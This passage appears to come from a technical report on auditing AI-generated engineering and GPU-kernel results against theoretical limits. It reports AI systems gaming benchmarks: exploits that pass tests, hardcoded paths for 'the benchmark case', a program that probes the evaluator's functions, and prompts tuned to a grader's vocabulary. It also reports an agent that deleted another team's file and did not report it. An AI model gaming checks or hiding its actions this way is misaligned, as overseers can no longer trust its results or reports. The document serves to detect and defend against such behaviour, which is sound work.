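AI systems have also found new ways to multiply matrices. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a Google DeepMind agent that evolves programs. The agent found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for such matrices in 56 years with a method that also works on blocks of larger matrices.

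AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by rewriting a program that searches for such methods. The evaluator rounded each candidate's coefficients to integers or half-integers before checking it. The result is an exact identity that anyone can confirm by multiplying out the terms, so a faulty timer or simulator cannot explain it.

A later version needs no complex numbers. In October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues reduced its additions, subtractions and scalings from 315 to 204 (*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*). A single 4 × 4 product then takes 252 operations, compared with 112 by the ordinary method. Using fewer multiplications reduces the total work only when the entries are themselves large blocks.

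Even then, the step from 49 multiplications to 48 is small. Dumas and colleagues give formulas for the operation counts of the 48-multiplication method and of a refined form of Strassen's method with fewer additions. Comparing the two shows that, without the further savings from a change of basis, the 48-multiplication method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. They do not report a measured speed-up. If an AI system claims that this discovery made its kernel twice as fast as the best existing one, the speed-up must come from something else.

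The theoretical exponent, which describes how the work grows as matrices get ever larger, also fell in 2026. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered it by about as much as most improvements of the previous 40 years. Within months, OpenAI lowered it further, to 9/4. Neither exponent gives a time limit for a 4,096-row matrix, because exponents leave out the constant factor. The H100's memory limit of 0.030 milliseconds does apply to a matrix of that size, whatever the algorithm, if the matrices are dense and stored in main memory.

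### Data with a known structure

The memory limit also assumes that the kernel has to read every number separately. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix A is the product of a tall matrix U with 64 columns and a wide matrix V with 64 rows. Computing U(VB) instead of AB reduces the number of operations by a factor of 32, from 137 billion to 4.3 billion. If the kernel receives U and V directly, it also reads about 1 megabyte instead of the 34 megabytes in A.

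A limit calculated from the dimensions of A and B doesn't account for any of this, or for the zeros in triangular matrices. Repeated rows can have the same effect.

A reviewer can check whether a kernel depends on such structure by running it on random matrices of the same size, where a kernel that does will slow down or give wrong answers. The dependence is acceptable, and the speed-up genuine, if every real input for the task will have the structure, but if only the test data happened to have it, the speed-up is an artifact of the benchmark.

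### Stacked solar cells

A solar cell made of one material can turn at most about 33.7% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. William Shockley and Hans Queisser derived this type of limit in 1961. Each material has an energy threshold called the band gap. Light particles (photons) with less energy than this pass through unused, and those with more lose the excess as heat.

A simplified example shows why stacking helps. Suppose sunlight consisted of equal numbers of photons with energies of 1.2 and 2.4 electronvolts. A cell with a gap of 1.2 electronvolts would use all the photons but get only 1.2 electronvolts from each, or 2.4 of every 3.6 that arrive. A cell with a gap of 2.4 would use only the higher-energy photons and also get 2.4 of every 3.6. With the second cell on top of the first, each cell would absorb the photons that match its gap, and the stack could in principle use all the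 energy.

The efficiency limit for a solar cell with two layers is about 45%, and for one with an unlimited number of layers about 68%. Real stacks have other losses and fall below these limits. In 2025 the manufacturer LONGi reported 34.85% for a layer of perovskite on silicon, which is above the single-material limit and well below the two-layer limit. Concentrating the light with lenses or mirrors raises the single-material limit to about 41%. If an AI system proposes a cell with an efficiency of 38%, a reviewer has to know how many layers it has and whether the light is concentrated before judging it.

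### When the simulation leaks the answer

In a simulation, the transmitter, the channel and the receiver are often parts of one program, so the receiver can obtain information that no real receiver would have.

One leak gives the receiver the true channel, which a real receiver has to estimate. This makes a design look better, but it cannot push the result above the Shannon limit, because the capacity formulas assume that the receiver knows the channel. So comparing the result with the limit will not expose the leak. A better test is to give the program a false channel value and leave the received signal unchanged. A receiver that estimates the channel from the signal will perform as before.

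A shared random seed can cause much larger errors. A seed is the starting number of a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A receiver that has the transmitter's seed can regenerate the data without using the signal, and one that has the channel's seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

Testing a neural receiver on its training data causes a similar problem. Suppose a simulation reuses 1,000 blocks of 8,192 bits. A receiver that has memorised them only has to identify which block arrived, which takes about 10 bits of information, but it appears to receive all 8,192. Testing on fresh data will expose this, and so will running the receiver as a separate program whose only input is the received samples.

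The same information can be a leak in one system and legitimate in another. Ekin describes a radar that uses a communication signal to locate objects. Its receiver divides the echo by the transmitted symbols, which are available to it because it sits next to the transmitter. If a phone did this, it would be a leak, because those symbols are the data the phone is supposed to receive.

Fast matrix multiplication can itself leak information between the rows of a matrix, which in a language model often represent successive pieces of text. Strassen's method adds rows together and then cancels the unwanted parts, but with 8-bit numbers, rounding can make the cancellation incomplete. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether later text could then affect how a model scored earlier text. They changed only the later text, which should have had no influence, and scored the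 same answers again.

With two versions of the FalconGEMM kernel, the model's choice changed on 7.5% and 4.2% of 240 multiple-choice questions, while with an ordinary 8-bit kernel it never changed. One of the two versions scored 32.9% and the ordinary kernel 33.8%, so the changes would be hard to detect from accuracy alone. Xie and colleagues then built a version that uses integer arithmetic, in which the cancellation is exact. It still needs only 49 block products instead of 64, and its output is bit-for-bit identical to that of the ordinary integer method. In a complete serving system, its throughput was 1.2% to 5.6% higher than that of the existing 8-bit floating-point kernels.

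### A full audit of an invented claim

In an invented example, an AI system proposes a radio link with a 64-point constellation and reports 9 bits per second per hertz at 18 dB.

For a single stream, 64 points carry at most 6 bits per symbol. Shannon's limit at an SNR of 18 dB is log₂ 64.1, also 6.0 bits. The claimed 9 bits is 50% above both, which doesn't match any common unit error. The reviewer may have misread the 18 dB as SNR when it is Eb/N0, the ratio of energy per bit to noise density. The SNR would then be nine times as high, or 27.5 dB, and Shannon's limit would rise to 9.15 bits. But one stream of 64 points would still carry at most 6 bits per symbol, so the reviewer needs the design files.

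In the first set of facts, the files describe one antenna at each end and confirm that 18 dB is the SNR per symbol. Each symbol carries 12 coded bits. Six determine the constellation point, and the other six determine which of 64 small rotations is applied to the whole constellation. Each group has its own rate-3/4 code, so each symbol carries 12 × 0.75 = 9 information bits.

1. *Was the claim misread?* Partly. With the rotations, the transmitter uses up to 4,096 different signal values, so the ceiling of 6 bits for 64 points does not apply. The 9 is also a figure per symbol. A real pulse would lower it, but would lower the ceiling for this link in the same proportion. The claim still exceeds Shannon's limit by 50%.
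2. *Is the simulation faulty?* The reviewer lowers the SNR to −30 dB, where the limit is 0.0014 bits per symbol. The link still delivers 4.5. The code shows that the receiver gets the rotations from a generator with the transmitter's seed. When the reviewer gives the receiver a different seed, every block fails.
3. *Is the limit wrong?* The reviewer recomputes it and gets 6.0 again. The same calculation gives a sensible answer for the V.34 modem.
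4. *Does an assumption fail?* The link has one antenna at each end, limited power and ordinary Gaussian noise, so the single-stream formula applies.

The claim is false. A transmitter and receiver can agree on a sequence of rotations in advance, but then the rotations carry no data. The points alone carry 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 information bits per symbol. This rate requires an SNR of at least 13.3 dB, so it is possible at 18 dB.

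In the second set of facts, the files describe four antennas at each end of the link, a building with rich scattering, and an average SNR of 18 dB at each receive antenna. The link sends four streams, each using a 64-point constellation (6 bits per symbol) and a rate-1/2 code. Pilots and guard intervals take up a quarter of the transmission, so the link carries 4 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9 bits per second per hertz.

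1. *Was the claim misread?* Yes, in one respect. The 64 points belong to each stream, so the constellations allow up to 24 bits per symbol period, not 6. The units are correct.
2. *Is the simulation faulty?* At −30 dB the link delivers nothing. With new seeds, new data and a receiver that runs as a separate program, it again reaches 9.
3. *Is the limit wrong?* The figure of 6.0 is correct for a single stream.
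4. *Does an assumption fail?* Yes. When the reviewer disconnects three antennas at each end, the rate falls to 2.25, which is what one stream should deliver. The multi-antenna limit is 19.7 on average, and the link sends 12 information bits per symbol period while it is transmitting data.

The claim is possible, and the reviewer was wrong to apply the single-stream limit. This verdict depends on the scattering, so the reviewer also needs the channel matrices from the simulation. If they had only one large eigenvalue, as they would for closely spaced antennas with a clear view of a distant receiver, the limit would be 8.0 bits per symbol period, or 10.0 if all the power were aimed into the one usable path, and sending 12 would be impossible.

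## What does a claim that passes still have to prove?

The four-antenna link in the second audit is claimed to send 12 information bits per symbol period, which is below its average limit of 19.7. This comparison shows only that the claim is possible. The claim would also pass if the link really delivered 8 bits and a bug in the simulator raised the figure to 12.

The largest false gain that can pass the check is the limit divided by the design's true performance. The best long error-correcting codes come within 0.04 dB of their limit, so a false power saving could pass only if it were about 1% or less. The bounds on the capacity of optical structures are looser, so much larger false gains could pass.

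### Exploits at believable speeds

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which AI models try to speed up real software. An attempt succeeds if the software still passes its tests and gains at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, had GPT-5 compare each attempt with the expert's version and the tests several times, and took the majority verdict on whether it was an exploit. On average, about 30% of a model's attempts were exploits. Some failed the tests, but exploits that passed every test made up 18% of all attempts.

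One task was to speed up the selection of rows from a table. If the requested row numbers are consecutive, a program can cut out a single slice, which is about 100 times faster than collecting the rows one by one. The expert's version checked every number in the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version that checked only the first, middle and last. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 passes that check, so the program returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The tests missed the error because they used random requests, which hardly ever pass the check. Comparing the program's speed with a hardware limit would not reveal the error either, because cutting a slice is that fast.

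Those models date from 2025. Newer ones vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

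These were not engineering design tasks, so the rates may not carry over. But even a low rate matters in a long search. At 0.8%, a search with 1,890 attempts would contain about 15 exploits, and if the search keeps the highest-scoring attempt, a single exploit can become the final result.

### A ceiling based on experience

Some researchers set their own limit below the theoretical one. In the CloudCast task, an AI system writes an algorithm to copy data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + cost in dollars), so the only limit the formula sets is 1, for a free transfer.

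Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used this task to compare search methods. They read the winning programs and found that genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, a cost of $99, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost below $66. One program, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the running software for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test plans and pick the best. Sakarvadia and colleagues then discarded every result above 0.015.

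This filter treats a record as a limit. It would reject a genuine algorithm that cut the cost by a third and accept an exploit that cut the cost from $99 to $70. The exploit is also a reason to doubt the ceiling, because if the program used the evaluator only to choose among valid plans, a cheaper plan exists and a genuine algorithm might find it.

Losing an occasional real advance does little harm when the goal is to compare the average results of search methods, but when the goal is to find the best algorithm, the lost advance may be the one being sought. A similar filter in 1993, set at the performance of the best earlier codes, would have thrown out turbo codes. It is safer to have someone read a program that crosses the threshold than to discard it automatically.

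A true lower limit on cost can also be calculated here. Every destination must receive all the data, and each gigabyte that arrives costs at least the price of the cheapest link into that region. No plan can cost less than the sum of these minimum charges.

### Why the winner looks too good

Even without a single exploit, the design with the highest score usually owes part of it to a lucky measurement. If all 1,890 candidates in the equalizer search were equally good and each had been measured once with a random error of 10%, the winner would look about 34% better than it is. (An error rate estimated from 100 lost blocks is about that uncertain, if the losses are independent.)

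The remedy is to measure the winner again with new random numbers and report only the new result. In this example, the new measurement will show no gain on average. A single new measurement has an error of 10%, but averaging 25 reduces the error to 2%.

In a real search, some designs are better than others. If their true performance also varies with a standard deviation of 10%, the winner will look about 48% better than the average candidate, and about half of that advantage will be real.

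Researchers sometimes remeasure the top 20 designs and then choose the best of those, which brings back a smaller version of the same problem. If the 20 are equally good, the new winner's second score will be about 19% too high, so that design needs a third measurement.

Repeating a measurement with the same evaluator can rule out a lucky result, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the evaluator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for identifying defects whose explanations were graded by a second language model. A change to the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% because it copied the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Using the same grader again would probably have produced another score near 80%, so the useful evidence came from precision,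 which the prompt change had not targeted.

### Gains that disappear on new settings

About 30% of the speed-ups in one set of GPU experiments disappeared when the settings changed. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each search, a model repeatedly rewrote a kernel for an Apple GPU, and the search kept a new version only if it scored higher on a few test settings. The score was the fraction of the hardware's speed limit that the kernel reached.

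After each search, Gallego measured the final kernel once on a setting that the search had not used. Of the 53 kernels that had gained at least 5% during the search, 16 failed this test. Six of them show the range of causes:

| Task and model | Speed-up in search | Speed-up on new setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check proof, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the case tested |
| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the sizes tested |
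| Binary multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Routine tuned for light use |
| Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answers | Wrong constant in untested code |
| Sorting into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
| Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | No room left below the hardware limit |

In the sum-check task, the parameter d was 2 in every setting the search used and 3 in the final test. Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left all other values to slower general code. Nobody had told the models to cheat, but the search rewarded only speed at d = 2.

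A reviewer would find no such special path in the binary multiplication kernel. The kernel had three copies of its shared routine per thread in the search settings and 15 in the final test. With 15, it needed more fast storage than the GPU had, and it ran at a third of its original speed.

On the new setting, the wave simulation's original kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware limit, so no kernel could have been more than about 3% faster. The wave simulation was therefore not a false gain. Gallego classed two of the 16 failures as harmless because the original kernels were already so close to the limit.

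The 30% figure probably understates the problem. The instructions for three tasks revealed the final setting by mistake. Four of the winning kernels contained separate code for that setting, and all four passed. When Gallego removed the information and ran the searches again, this kind of code disappeared. One kernel's speed-up on the final setting was 2.31 with the information and 0.68 without it.

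Keeping the final setting secret is therefore necessary, but a model can still guess it if there are only a few standard options. A change in the data is harder to anticipate. For the bucket task, the final test replaced evenly spread numbers with heavily clustered ones, and no model had written special code for clustered numbers.

A test also becomes less reliable as a search learns from its results. Gallego proves that a search can inflate its score by an amount proportional to √(k ÷ N), where k is the number of comparisons it learns from and N is the number of test cases. A search that learns from four times as many comparisons therefore needs four times as many test cases to keep the possible inflation the same.

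The other 37 kernels kept their gains. In the lookup task, speed-ups of 4.8 to 27 times held after a switch to a different number system, so a hidden test doesn't reject everything.

### Fast kernels with wrong answers

KernelBench's original correctness check runs a kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts an answer that differs from the correct one by up to 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. This tolerance is far too loose for some tasks. The outputs of a softmax over 4,096 numbers average 0.00024, so a kernel that returned only zeros would usually pass.

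*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a stricter check on 2,638 AI-written kernels that earlier tests had accepted. KernelBench's original check passed 2,472 of them, and 1,487 of those (60%) failed the stricter one. Tightening KernelBench's tolerance helped only a little, since KernelBench still passed 1,263 kernels that failed the stricter check. One faulty kernel returned "not a number" when an input value was a million. Some applications will never produce such an input, so not all of the 1,487 would fail in practice.

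Other errors depend on what else the GPU is doing. *Omokage* (2026) describes an AI-written equation-solving kernel whose result depended on which of several parallel threads finished first. It gave a wrong answer in 3 of 50,350 calls on an idle GPU, and in 11.9% of calls when four processes shared the GPU. If the errors are independent, a five-call test would catch this bug about once in 3,400 attempts on the idle GPU and nearly half the time on the shared GPU. A 40-call test on the shared GPU would almost certainly catch it.

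In the same work, another kernel gave the right result on the first call and a wrong one on the second, because it continued from its previous result instead of starting again. A test that calls each kernel only once can't find this error.

A better checker also needs testing. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) presents a checker that varies the inputs and compares the answers with a high-precision calculation. It caught all nine kernels with known bugs and passed all 15 correct ones. The correct kernels matter because a checker that rejected everything would also catch all nine bugs. With only nine buggy kernels, though, a checker that misses a quarter of all bugs would still catch all nine about one time in 13.

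### What the gain is worth in a complete system

A correct, fast kernel may still make little difference to the software that uses it. If the kernel accounts for a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured f for seven real workloads and found that AI-written kernels could replace between 8.9% and 58.2% of the running time. Even infinitely fast kernels would make the whole program only 1.10 times as fast at 8.9% and 2.39 times as fast at 58.2%.

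Agarwal and colleagues estimate a realistic overall gain of about 1% for transformers, the networks behind language models, because 80–86% of the time goes to library kernels that experts have already optimised. They project a gain of 8.6% for recommendation systems.

One kernel in their own results had a measured 283-fold speed-up but had written only 0.3% of its output. Doing 0.3% of the work could make a kernel up to 333 times as fast, so the missing output could explain the speed-up.

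A gain can also disappear when the baseline is faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports results for seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, using hidden tests and a PyTorch baseline running in TF32, a faster and less precise number format. No model had an average speed-up above 1 at any difficulty level. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.85 in the NVIDIA experiments described earlier, but there it had 40 attempts per task and could calculate in FP16.

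*FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels that are faster when tested alone often slow down the software that serves language models to users. Most benchmarks leave out that software's interfaces, compilers and mix of requests.

### An evaluator that is hard to fool

PhysDesignBench, the benchmark by Momeni and colleagues, combines several of these defences. It has 16 open-ended tasks and 10 in which an agent must rebuild a device from a published paper. The agent can test designs on the evaluator a limited number of times before submitting a final version.

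The isolated evaluator rebuilds and rescores every final design, so the figures in the agent's own report don't affect the score. Several of the checks a design must pass first are theoretical limits. For example, a bend in an optical waveguide may transmit at most 100% of the light that enters it. For one beam splitter, the two outputs may total as much as 101% of the input, which allows for small numerical errors but also leaves room for a false gain of up to 1%.

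Before using an evaluator, experts tested it on valid designs and on deliberately invalid ones. They also produced or verified a reference solution for every task, so an agent can't fail because the task is impossible.

Validity is weak evidence that a design will pass. GPT-6 Astra's 16 open-ended designs were all valid, but only two passed, even though a pass allows a 5% shortfall on each target. Every rebuilt device was also valid, but no agent passed more than three of the ten rebuilding tasks.

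An agent's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its claim was correct. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon called its temperature calibration exact, but it had treated each heater in isolation, while the evaluator modelled how all 30 heaters warmed each other.

The trial runs and the final grading both rely on simulation, so a design that exploits a simulator error could pass both. Some tasks reduce this risk by simulating up to 12 manufacturing variations. Momeni and colleagues still warn that a passing design may be hard to manufacture or may behave differently in an experiment.

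### What to ask for after the limit check

The evidence for a claim that passes the limit check should come roughly in order of cost:

1. *A rerun of the winner.* It should use new random numbers and enough repeats to make the remaining error much smaller than the claimed gain.
2. *A search for shortcuts.* A person or another AI system reads the design and asks where the gain comes from.
3. *A hidden test.* It changes the sizes, the data and the load, and measures performance as well as correctness.
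4. *An independent calculation.* A different simulator or evaluator compares the design with the strongest existing one.
5. *A trial in the complete system.* For a kernel this means the real software, and for a radio receiver the whole link.
6. *A physical test.* Someone builds the device and measures it under the conditions in the claim.

The second step is becoming harder for people to do alone. The AI-written kernels in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and agents write them faster than anyone can audit them, so the later tests matter more.

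Someone with no stake in the result should control the hidden test and any tests that follow it. SOL-ExecBench, for example, times submitted kernels on its own GPU, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private. That person should run the final test once, after the search has ended. If the designers use the result to improve the design, the next version needs a new test.
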